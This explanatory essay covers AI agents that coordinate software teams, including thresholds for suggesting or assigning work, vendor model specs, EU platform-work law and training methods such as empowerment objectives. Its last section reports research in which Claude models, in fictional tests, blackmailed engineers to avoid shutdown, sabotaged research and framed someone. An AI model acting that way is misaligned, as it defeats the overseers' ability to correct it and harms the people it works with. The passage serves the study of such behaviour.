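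Field experiments on allocation don't measure whether people keep the skill and attention to correct the coordinator. In *Better Together?* (2025), teams deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate could consult an algorithm's risk score for a random selection of families. The experiment can show whether the score improves the teams' current decisions, but it isn't designed to show whether they would decide worse after two years of relying on it.

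At least three skills seem to be at risk. One is estimating how long work will take. People learn this by guessing, finding out that they were wrong and remembering why. Maya allows an extra day for card work because she once promised Thursday and delivered on Monday. If the coordinator sets every date, she makes no guesses, and she learns from a missed date only that the agent was wrong. The agent's estimates may then get worse, because nobody is left who knows enough to correct them.

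Negotiating skill is probably harder to recover. When Tom wants Maya to put his release ahead of her dashboard, he has to find out what the dashboard is for, offer something in return and judge how firmly she means no. They may both learn who owes whom a favour and which deadlines are real. An agent that reorders their tasks overnight removes the need for that conversation. The restaurant-chain worker who said colleagues talked less after software took over the rota described this kind of loss, although talking less doesn't prove that people have become worse at negotiating.

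Noticing work that nobody owns may be the easiest of the three skills to lose, because it depends on people looking without being asked. The Claude Tag recipe that posts a list of unowned requests every Friday is useful, but it also gives everyone a reason to stop looking on other days. The list will miss work that never became a request, such as fixing the refund script when it no longer matches the card module.

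Supporters of assignment can answer that many teams already lack these skills. People are often too optimistic about deadlines, some avoid negotiating, and many bugs go unowned on teams without an agent. A coordinator that showed Maya her last ten estimates next to the actual times might teach her more than years of relying on memory. And if the agent plans better than people do and is nearly always available, a team may lose little by forgetting how to plan, just as most people lose little by forgetting long division.

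The comparison with a calculator works less well for an agent whose model a vendor can replace overnight, as happened to the one at Andon Market. The coordinator also depends on things that only its users know, which a calculator doesn't. It needs Maya to tell it that two hours is too short for the fix, and she can only do that if she can still estimate.

Ordinary records won't settle whether people are keeping the skill to correct the coordinator. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data from AI tools in use show how well people apply the abilities they have, but much less about whether they are forming new ones. A coordinator's logs could show tickets closing faster every month while the team was losing its ability to plan without the coordinator.

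A better test would randomly give some teams a coordinator and have the others organise themselves for at least six months. Before seeing any date from the agent, everyone would take a few seconds to privately write down how long they expect their next task to take. If Maya guesses two, five and three hours and the tasks take three, five and six, her average error is (1 + 0 + 3) ÷ 3, or about 1.3 hours. If errors rose in the teams with an agent but not in the others, that would be evidence that people were losing the skill of estimating. To test negotiation, researchers could give each team two urgent jobs that need the same person and see whether the team's agreement holds for a week. To test whether people notice work nobody owns, they could record how long a real request waits for an owner when the agent is off.

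The colonoscopy studies show that the timing of these measurements matters. A test on an occasional day without the agent would show how a team copes with a sudden outage. A test several weeks after the agent was removed would show whether the team had lost the skill itself. If teams did badly on the first test but well on the second, they would mainly need a clear warning whenever the agent stops working. If they did badly on both, they would need regular practice at planning without it. Planting errors in the agent's plans tests a different skill, because people might spot a bad plan and still be unable to make a good one.

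New employees need a separate comparison. Experienced leads already have years of practice at planning, so a six-month trial could show no loss of skill among them even if junior engineers were learning nothing. Researchers would have to follow new employees on teams with and without a coordinator, then ask both groups to plan a week's work unaided. The difference might take a year or two to appear, and by then the company would probably have changed the agent at least once.

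## How to write the rule for when to suggest, assign or abstain

A team that installs a coordinator today has to tell it when to act long before anyone finishes a comparison like that. The agent will often be unsure whether acting would help. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) offers a general method for such cases. The program estimates how likely its help is to be useful, calculates the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing, and picks the option with the highest value.

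### A scheduling assistant from 1999

Horvitz built the method into LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings in Microsoft Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to check their calendar or make an appointment. It had learned this from about 1,000 messages, half of them about scheduling. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If the probability was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the person to correct. If the probability was in between, it asked the person first.

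Asking works best when the agent is moderately confident that the user wants an appointment, because it limits the disappointment whether or not the user wants one. A question is less useful than an appointment that is already filled in, but it annoys the user less than an unwanted calendar window.

The right cut-off points depend on the situation. The program should be surer before it acts when someone is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted window does more harm then. It can be less sure when someone is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. LookOut's users could enter their own values for each outcome or set the two cut-off probabilities directly.

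Two smaller features of LookOut would also suit a coordinator. When the program couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent that can't choose between Maya and Tom could write only that the bug needs someone who knows the card module. LookOut also withdrew a question after a while if the user ignored it. A coordinator's unanswered suggestions could expire too, so that they don't reappear every morning and start to feel like orders.

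### Thresholds for a coordinator

The same calculation works for assigning, suggesting and abstaining. The values below are invented for illustration. "Right" means that giving Maya the bug is the best choice for the team.

| Choice | Value if the agent is right | Value if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assign | 10 | −20 |
| Suggest | 7 | −4 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

A correct suggestion is worth less than a correct assignment because it takes longer and Maya may decline it. A wrong suggestion does less damage because she will usually notice the mistake. If *p* is the probability that the agent is right, the expected values are:

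- Assign: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- Suggest: 7*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 4
- Abstain: 0

Suggesting beats abstaining when 11*p* − 4 is above 0, which means *p* is above 4/11, or about 0.36. Assigning beats suggesting when 30*p* − 20 is above 11*p* − 4, which means *p* is above 16/19, or about 0.84. Between those two points, the agent should suggest.

A team can calculate each threshold from two numbers: the extra benefit of the more directive option if the agent is right, and the extra harm if it is wrong. Moving from a suggestion to an assignment gains 3 if the agent is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, so the threshold is 16 ÷ (16 + 3), again 0.84. Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so the team doesn't have to agree on a whole table of values. If the extra harm of a mistaken order is about five times the extra benefit of a correct one, the threshold is about 5/6, or 0.83.

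Now suppose each assignment also carries a penalty of 1.5 for lost practice and initiative. The extra gain from assigning falls from 3 to 1.5, the extra loss rises from 16 to 17.5, and the threshold rises to 17.5/19, or 0.92. An agent that is right nine times in ten would assign the bug without the penalty and suggest it with the penalty. Even a small penalty has a large effect here because a correct assignment was worth only 3 more than a correct suggestion.

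The other variation concerns complacency. Suppose carrying out a wrong suggestion has a value of −20, the same as a wrong assignment, and reading one and turning it down has a value of −2. The original value of −4 then describes people who accept one wrong suggestion in nine, since (1/9 × −20) + (8/9 × −2) = −4. If they become complacent and accept five in nine, the average value falls to −12.

| Assumption | Suggest above | Assign above |
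|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Each assignment costs an extra 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| People wave suggestions through | 0.63 | 0.73 |

When people stop checking, suggesting is the best choice only between 0.63 and 0.73. Most of the advantage of suggesting came from people catching mistakes, so without their checks the agent should abstain much more often.

The formula also implies that the agent should assign more often when people are complacent, which is perverse. If the agent is 80% likely to be right, complacency lowers the value of a suggestion from 4.8 to 3.2, while an assignment is still worth 4. Assigning becomes the best option, but the team ends up with 4 instead of 4.8. An agent that applied the formula mechanically would gain authority over people because they had stopped checking it. A better response is to get people thinking again, for example by posting several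 candidates or only the facts.

The penalty of 1.5 should arguably also apply to suggestions that people accept without thinking, because this gives them no more practice than following an order. Suggesting is then the best option only between 0.71 and 0.73, so the choice is practically between giving orders and saying nothing.

### What the formula leaves out

LookOut served one person, who was affected by both its good and bad guesses. A coordinator's choices also affect people who aren't part of the exchange. Giving Maya the bug might be worth 10 to the team as a whole but delay Tom's release by a day. The team's total doesn't show whether Tom is the one who loses out every time.

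Harm that builds up over months doesn't fit well either. The charge of 1.5 is the same for Maya's first assignment and her hundredth, but the real harm is probably negligible for one bug and large for a year in which she planned nothing herself. Every assignment could therefore pass the test even if the year as a whole would fail it. A cap, such as assigning no more than a quarter of anyone's week, would be cruder but safer. The MIT roboticists used a similar cap on unwanted jobs when they couldn't find a good weight for people's preferences.

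The agent may also misjudge how often it is right. If it estimates *p* at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.75, it will assign the bug expecting a value of 7 but get 2.5 on average, when a suggestion would have produced 4.25. LookOut could improve its estimates by watching whether people opened their calendars soon after reading a message. A coordinator gets no such clear signal, since nobody finds out how the fix would have gone if Tom had done it.

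In a company, the people who choose these values may not be the ones who get the orders. Suppose a manager sets the penalty for a wrong assignment at 8 instead of 20. The threshold for assigning drops to 4/7, or about 0.57, so Maya starts getting orders that may be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and she would have no way of knowing why.

### Conditions that people can check

If a rule names the conditions that make assigning or suggesting more sensible, Maya can point to the one the agent got wrong, whereas a hidden probability is hard to argue with. The October version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, gives a related reason for writing down default behaviour. A model could in theory work out what to do from broad principles each time, but this is impractical and makes the model's behaviour less predictable.

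Urgency is the clearest reason to assign. During an outage, a good suggestion might be worth 3 instead of 7, because half an hour could pass before anyone acts on it. With the other values unchanged, the threshold for assigning falls from 0.84 to 0.70.

Reversibility matters about as much. The manager's figure of 8 would be fair if Maya could hand the bug back within minutes with a short reason. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a September 2025 principle that agents should prefer reversible approaches and disclose irreversible actions. But reversing an assignment in the ticket system doesn't restore the time already spent on it, such as Maya's morning if she returns the bug at noon.

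Interdependent tasks are a reason to make a joint plan, but the team may already have one. The agent should therefore check whether anyone is stuck waiting for a colleague, and whether the two have already agreed how to resolve it.

When people know more than the agent does, as the managers in Peru did about their analysts, the agent should ask them before it proposes anything.

Newcomers may want clear instructions, but they also need practice at planning. Unless the work is urgent, the agent should ask for their plan before giving instructions.

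Unlike the other conditions, consent should determine whether the agent may assign a kind of work at all, however confident the agent is. Teams should give consent separately for each kind of decision, because agreeing to let the agent assign shifts on a support rota doesn't mean agreeing to let it assign other work.

The team's consent can also become outdated, so the team should decide again every few months. Ines may have voted against the arrangement, and engineers who join next year will never have voted on it. If a manager imposes the coordinator, the team hasn't consented, and the rule shouldn't be written as if it had.

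### A sample rule

A payments team could turn these conditions into instructions such as the following:

1. Take part only in the kinds of decision the team has listed. Stay out of others unless someone asks.
2. Before you speak, check whether somebody is already handling the matter. If you can't tell, ask.
3. Suggest by default. Give your reason, offer more than one option where you can, and let people decline without explaining.
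4. Assign only the kinds of work the team has agreed you may assign, and only if waiting would cause serious harm or leave someone unable to work. Say why, and name the person who can overrule you. Pass the task on if the assignee gives a reason or doesn't answer in time.
5. Leave goals and methods to the people doing the work. Ask how long a task will take before you set a date.
6. If someone is still learning to plan this kind of work, ask for their plan before you offer yours, unless the delay would cause serious harm.
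7. If two people give you conflicting instructions, tell both of them and let the team's lead decide.
8. If people accept nearly everything you suggest, offer facts or more options. Never treat their agreement as a reason to assign more.

Nobody has tested this rule, but applying it to three imaginary cases shows where it gives sensible answers and where the team would have to add to it.

At two in the afternoon, every payment with a saved card starts to fail. The team has agreed that the agent may assign such incidents to whoever is on call, and Maya is on call. Nobody has replied to the alert, so the agent immediately assigns her the incident, explains that customers can't pay, and names the payments lead as the person who can overrule the assignment. If she doesn't answer within five minutes, the agent assigns it to Tom. The agent doesn't tell them how to make the repair. Ines is new and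 would learn a lot from organising the response, but customers would have to wait too long, so she watches this time.

The agent's permission to assign tasks ends once payments work again. Rewriting the module to stop it breaking is ordinary work, so the agent can only suggest it. Without that limit, a single emergency could justify weeks of orders. The team also needs to define serious harm, ideally with a figure such as more than 1% of payments failing, or an impatient product manager will claim it for every bug.

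In a **routine rota**, one engineer each day answers technical questions from customer support. The questions are rarely urgent, but an empty shift leaves the support staff with nobody to ask, so rule 4 allows the agent to assign shifts if the team has agreed. The agent has everyone's calendars and can keep a fair count of shifts. With eight engineers and 20 working days a month, each engineer should do five shifts every two months.

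Rule 4 requires anyone who wants to get out of a shift to give a reason, which works badly for someone who wants Tuesday off for a medical appointment they would rather not mention. The team could let people swap shifts without explaining, as long as a colleague agrees to take their place, since the support staff only need somebody on duty. Ines could also draft the rota one month in four, so that at least one person besides the agent knows how to do it.

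Maya, Tom and Ines are researching why customers with saved cards abandon their purchases. They don't yet know which questions will matter, and they will probably change direction several times. The team has listed only one kind of decision for the agent to make, booking the shared test server. On everything else, the agent waits until someone asks.

Then Tom and Ines start analysing the same data without realising it. Under rule 1 the agent would keep quiet, and they could lose two days. The obvious fix is to let the agent point out duplicated work without proposing who should stop. Two people sometimes repeat an analysis on purpose to check each other, and they know better than the agent whether they are doing that.

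### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The team's rule is only one layer of instructions. The companies that build the models also publish documents on how those models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. It says that the text plays a crucial role in training, though that does not establish whether the training works.

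OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec*. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new version's five core values is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

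*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the Spec, which consists mainly of principles and rules of action, with the constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. A coordinator probably needs some of both. Maya can point to a written rule when she objects, but Google's Team Agent would not have learned every unwritten custom in its teams from a list of rules.

Both companies want models to let people make their own decisions. In a summary of its constitution, Anthropic says Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

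Under this principle, a coordinator that correctly predicts Maya would agree to take the bug still has to ask her. But the principle protects the person the model is working for. If Tom asks the agent to give Maya the bug, the user is Tom, not Maya, and being faithful to his intent means assigning it to her.

The same problem affects another of OpenAI's September 2025 principles for agents. OpenAI compares an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The agent may act only within the scope the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted. Tom could agree to a scope that includes reorganising Maya's afternoon, even if she has never seen it.

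The new Spec also makes controlling side effects a default that users can explicitly override, which they could not do before. Mowshowitz regrets this but cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. But a coordinator's side effects fall largely on colleagues, so if Tom tells the agent to get his release out and not to worry about disruption, he is giving up a protection that mostly benefits other people.

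OpenAI's guidance on reliance has been more specific about emotional dependence than about loss of skills. A section it added in October 2025 discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the model. The new value of human agency applies more directly to a team that forgets how to plan its own week, since people who can no longer plan are less able to act for themselves.

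Anthropic's document lists three kinds of "principal" that Claude answers to: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. OpenAI's document sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules outrank developers' instructions, which outrank users'. These categories help when a company's standing instructions conflict with an employee's request, but they don't by themselves rank Maya and Tom, who are both users.

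In the October 2025 Spec, if two instructions at the same level conflicted, the later one replaced the earlier one. That makes sense when one person changes their mind, but in a shared channel it would give priority to whichever colleague wrote last. The sample rule therefore sends such conflicts to the team's lead. The new version of the Spec revises the chain of command, although Mowshowitz considers it fundamentally unchanged.

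OpenAI gave developers a lot of freedom in the 2025 version because it expected those who restrict their users too much to lose customers to competitors. This argument is weak for workplace software because the employer buys the coordinator, and an engineer who dislikes it can't switch to another without changing jobs.

In March 2026, OpenAI defended the chain of command by saying that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Its models are supposed to follow instructions instead of pursuing their own idea of what benefits humanity. This is reasonable, since few people would want a coordinator that ignored the team in the name of a higher goal. But in a company, where a coordinator passes instructions on to other people, the chain of command mostly protects the freedom of whoever gives them.

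In a training lesson on human-agent teams, Anthropic recommends that people always set the overall goal, that every person and agent have a defined role, and that teams give an agent autonomy in proportion to the reliability it has shown. It also tells teams to leave decisions that need judgement to a person.

In one exercise from the lesson, the agent proposes a roster of who leads each job, how often the job runs and how someone checks the work. It also marks the decisions that need judgement and guesses the team's goal in one sentence, which a person then corrects. This is a suggestion in the sense used here. Every team with a coordinator should know who would approve or reject an agent's unrequested proposal, a question the lesson also raises.

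The hard part is deciding which decisions need judgement. The choice between Maya and Tom can seem to depend only on who is free, even though Tom has asked to learn the module. Demonstrated reliability is also a narrow test, because it doesn't measure how the agent affects the team. An agent could assign bugs faultlessly for a year, and so be allowed to assign more, while the engineers lost the habit of choosing work for themselves. A team that follows this advice should therefore check on its people as well as the agent before it widens the agent's role.

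### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, already limits some forms of automated management for people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. *A window of opportunity at risk* cites an official estimate of more than 28 million such workers.

The Directive requires platforms to have people oversee their automated systems and to evaluate, at least every two years, how the systems' decisions affect workers. The overseers must have authority to override those decisions. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and request a review, and the platform must answer that request within two weeks. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract.

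The dismissal at Andon Market shows how little that last requirement might achieve on its own. Luna recommended dismissing the employee, and people at Andon Labs made the decision. A platform could satisfy the wording with a similar process, even if the people deciding approved every recommendation after a glance. The right to a review offers somewhat more protection because it obliges someone to look again at a particular worker's case.

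Most software teams fall outside the Directive because an ordinary employer isn't a digital labour platform, but freelancers may be covered. Linklaters explains that the rules depend on where people physically do the work, using the example of a coder in Germany working for a British company with a British customer. The rules could apply if that coder got the job through a platform whose agent assigns the tickets. Salaried engineers have to rely on other laws, such as the limits EU data protection law places on fully automated decisions with serious effects.

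Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Until they do, workers generally can't enforce it against a private company. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow in mid-August. The Czech government had published a draft act, but expected its main provisions to take effect only on 1 January 2027, a month late.

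In May, the German government was still drafting its law and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Ireland had begun work on legislation by March, as Arthur Cox's *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* found that Hungary had taken no steps.

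A software team can adopt similar protections without waiting for a law. It could add a line to its rule saying that only a person may decide on discipline or dismissal, after reading the record and hearing from the employee. It could also promise that anyone who objects to a pattern of assignments will get an answer from a named person within two weeks. If Ines has been assigned the refunds five weeks in a row, for example, she could raise it with that person.

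## How to train an agent to follow such a rule

A team can put its rule in the agent's instructions, but how reliably the agent follows the rule depends largely on how the agent was trained. After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding good outputs, which makes such outputs more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings of single answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

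Rewards based on finished tickets or on ratings give an agent no credit for what people later start, learn or decide for themselves. Suppose a coordinator can assign the card bug to Maya, who will fix it in two hours, or ask who wants it, in which case Tom will take it and need six. A reward for finished tickets favours assigning it to Maya. What Tom would have learned becomes useful only when the module breaks during Maya's holiday, long after training has scored the choice. Ratings have a different bias, because the person who rates the agent is often the one who asked it for something. If Tom wants the bug off his list and the agent orders Maya to take it, he may well give the agent top marks.

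Each method below solves part of the problem, but none directly rewards a team's initiative. Researchers designed most of them for one person working with one machine, so a developer would have to adapt those for a team.

### Learning when to defer

One approach, learning to defer, trains a model to leave some decisions to a person. An early example is David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel's *Predict Responsibly*. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a "rejector", which determines whether each case gets that prediction or goes to a human expert. The training tries to minimise total mistakes, counting the classifier's on the cases it handles and the expert's on the rest.

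Suppose an agent must choose owners for 60 card bugs and 40 login bugs. It chooses well for 90% of the card bugs and 50% of the login bugs, while the team's lead chooses well for 75% of both. The agent alone gets 54 + 20 = 74 right, and the lead alone gets 75. If the agent handles the card bugs and leaves the login bugs to the lead, they get 54 + 30 = 84 right.

A count of mistakes is hard to train on because a small improvement to the model often leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag use a smooth substitute instead. It is "consistent", meaning that with enough data it leads to the same decisions as the count.

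The method needs past cases that record both the right answer and the expert's answer. A team has plenty of records of what its lead decided, but hardly any of whether another choice would have worked better. The objective also ignores the value of practice. If the agent's success with login bugs rises from 50% to 80%, it will stop asking the lead about anything, and the lead's judgement will probably get worse from lack of practice. Developers could add a penalty for every decision the agent makes itself, like the one for lost practice in the expected-value formula.

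A team also has several experts, and the best one may be busy. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) addresses the choice among experts, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses congestion. A coordinator that ignored congestion would send Maya every question once it learned that she gives the best answers.

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict whether a programmer would accept suggested code, so that a programming assistant could withhold suggestions likely to be rejected. In past data from 535 programmers, this would have avoided a significant share of the rejected suggestions. But they found that using acceptance as the reward can lower the quality of the suggestions. A coordinator rewarded for acceptance might offer only easy tickets, mostly to people who never say no.

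### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a model for what its reply leads to later in the conversation. The training has four steps:

1. The model writes a possible reply to the user.
2. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. It has a goal that the first model can't see, such as ending up with a particular article.
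3. The program scores the whole conversation.
4. It repeats the simulation, averages the scores, and uses the average as the reward for the original reply.

The score is *task success* − min(*λ* × *length*, 1) + *interactivity*. Task success measures how close the result is to the hidden goal. The middle term penalises long conversations by at most 1, and *λ* sets how quickly the penalty grows with length. A language model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

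Under this score, a question can rate higher than an immediate answer. In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model removed common words without asking, and the final program was wrong. The trained model first asked which splitting method the user wanted, and its final program was correct. A reward based only on the immediate reply would have favoured the untrained model's, since it looked more complete.

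Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on simulated editing, coding and mathematics conversations. It did about 18.5% better on the tasks than the best comparison model, although it still solved few of the hard problems. They then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. Compared with the original, people were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model and spent 10.4% less time. The model with only instructions was the slowest, and one person complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". This is some evidence that prompt instructions alone can't give a model good judgement about when to ask.

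The trained model also asked too many questions. Wu and colleagues tested it on questions it had not trained on, which were about short texts and sometimes ambiguous.

| Model | Asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 16% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 53% | 72% |

If 10 of 100 questions are ambiguous, the trained model asks about four more useful clarifying questions than the original model and 16 more needless ones. In a team channel, eight people might read each clarifying question. A coordinator's training should therefore multiply the length penalty by the number of readers and remove the cap on the penalty, because once a message reaches the cap, making it longer adds no further penalty.

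Training an agent to consider longer-term effects is harder. Wu and colleagues found that simulating two future turns was a good compromise between results and the amount of computation, but a coordinator's effect on Maya may take months to appear. A longer simulation wouldn't solve this by itself, because each simulated user starts with a fixed goal and helps the model reach it, while initiative includes setting the goal. No simulated engineer in such training would notice a third card fault and decide that the module needs a rewrite, so the agent could never learn to leave room for such decisions.

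### Rewarding people's control over what happens

Empowerment objectives avoid the need to know anyone's goal. They reward an assistant for increasing how much a person's actions affect what happens next. For a person in situation *s*, empowerment is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S* | *s*)

where *A* is the person's next few actions, *S* is the situation that results, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *S*.

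When each action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results a person can bring about. If Maya can start any of four tasks and each leads to a different result by Friday, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the coordinator rearranges everyone's work each noon so that Friday's result is the same whichever task she picks, her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even though she can still choose among four tasks.

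*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added this quantity, multiplied by a weight *c*, to an assistant's ordinary reward. In a simple simulation, the assistant could move blocks that surrounded a person trying to reach a particular square. An assistant that guessed the person's goal from a short list always succeeded when the list included the true goal, taking 2.6 steps on average. When the list didn't include it, the assistant succeeded only 55% of the time, because it sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The empowerment assistant, which didn't guess a goal, always succeeded but took 4.8 steps. Rewarding empowerment instead of guessing the goal therefore makes sense when a wrong guess does real harm and a few extra steps don't matter.

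Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with help from a copilot program that couldn't see the landing site. Empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the copilot used a rough substitute, which was how widely the end points of ten random flights from the current position were spread. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with a copilot that had no empowerment reward. They also reported more control (4.7 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the survey asked enough questions that this difference could be due to chance.

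The weight *c* had to be small. When it was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered to keep every possible landing open, so the craft never landed.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) changes the quantity to "effective empowerment", which measures the influence of what people actually do rather than the most influence they could have if they acted to maximize it. The program learns to predict the future with and without knowing the person's action, and rewards the assistant when knowing the action makes a large difference to the prediction. If the dashboard has a 20% chance of being ready by Friday before anyone knows what Maya will do, and an 80% chance once she starts on it, her choice scores log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 2 bits for that outcome.

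In a cooking game with a simulated human, an assistant trained this way scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for one using the method from 2020. In another kitchen, the new assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. A coordinator should do much the same when an engineer starts work nobody requested. But the humans in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show whether real people would get bored or lose the habit of taking initiative.

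Myers and colleagues point out that maximising people's options can conflict with what they want. Parents of a young child have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. A coordinator trained to maximise empowerment might keep two designs for the card module open, avoid setting a release date, and post a dozen possible tasks every morning. But initiative requires persistence as well as choice, and an engineer who commits to a rewrite deliberately gives up other projects. So empowerment works better as a modest addition to another goal, as in the spacecraft experiment, than as the only goal.

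### Stopping where the person should decide

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. The reasoning is that writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

To produce training examples, the program takes an existing piece of code, picks a random point in it, and has a language model calculate how likely the text after that point is. It keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a cut-off, and trains the assistant to write that much. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 30%. Multiplying these in order gives combined probabilities of 95%, 86%, 77% and 23%, so with a cut-off of 80% the assistant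 learns to write two pieces and stop.

This method needs only finished text, not ratings or a record of what people accepted. Ellis and colleagues used attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming problems, although another AI model wrote the solutions. A simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with this method than with a comparison model that had learned to copy the next stretch of code.

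In their user study, 18 people each worked for 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
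| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People clearly preferred the assistant that did less, though they turned down more than nine in ten suggestions from both assistants. The measures don't show whether they made better design decisions. The cut-off also mattered: most of the simulations used roughly 80%, but participants in a pilot preferred about 6%, which lets the assistant write much more before it stops. So the theory describes the kind of point where the assistant should stop, but finding that point required people's reactions.

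A version for coordination could learn from a team's past tickets and messages. It would create the ticket, link last week's change and ask for the missing error log, since those steps hardly vary. It would stop before assigning the bug if past assignments varied. But a predictable choice can still be important. If the lead has given every card bug to Maya for two years, the agent will learn to assign the next one to her, and Tom, who has asked to learn the module, will never get the chance. Developers would have to mark certain decisions that the agent must always leave to people, even when it can easily guess the answer.

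### When one person's options shrink another's

Empowering one colleague can also disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms and time slots, which makes it harder for everyone else to organise their work. The assistant can do this without intending harm, because its training gave it no reason to consider people it wasn't serving.

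They tested this in small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They subtracted the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant from the bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. A positive result means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Depending on the conditions, this happened in 27–96% of the randomly generated worlds. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by choosing a different objective, without making the assistant weaker.

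The simulated bystanders followed fixed habits, but real colleagues would start booking rooms earlier or complain to the manager. The results are therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it would occur in an office.

The obvious remedy, adding up everyone's empowerment, can hide an unfair result. Suppose Tom and Maya each have 2 bits of empowerment. The agent moves Tom's support work to Maya, which raises Tom's total to 4 and lowers Maya's to 1. The sum rises from 4 to 5, so the agent is rewarded for a change that leaves Maya worse off. Rewarding the agent for the lowest individual figure would prevent that, but it would also block some changes that help seven people and slightly inconvenience the eighth. The team would have to choose between these measures, because the mathematics of empowerment doesn't determine whose options matter most.

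### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

The methods described so far build deference into a numerical reward. Developers can also train a model on written principles and the reasons for them, and Anthropic has tested how far such training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful behavior by Claude models rather than coordination. In fictional tests, some of these models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

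They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they trained it on new examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. They got those explanations by temporarily giving the model extra instructions. The most effective instructions were to admit uncertainty, object openly to rules it found unjust, and leave the final decision to humans. These would also be decent instructions for a coordinator.

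A smaller set of examples, less similar to the test, worked just as well. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The set contained 3 million tokens (pieces of text), while training on examples of resisting temptation took about 85 million tokens to get a comparable result. The model trained on advice also did better on a broad audit of its behaviour. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

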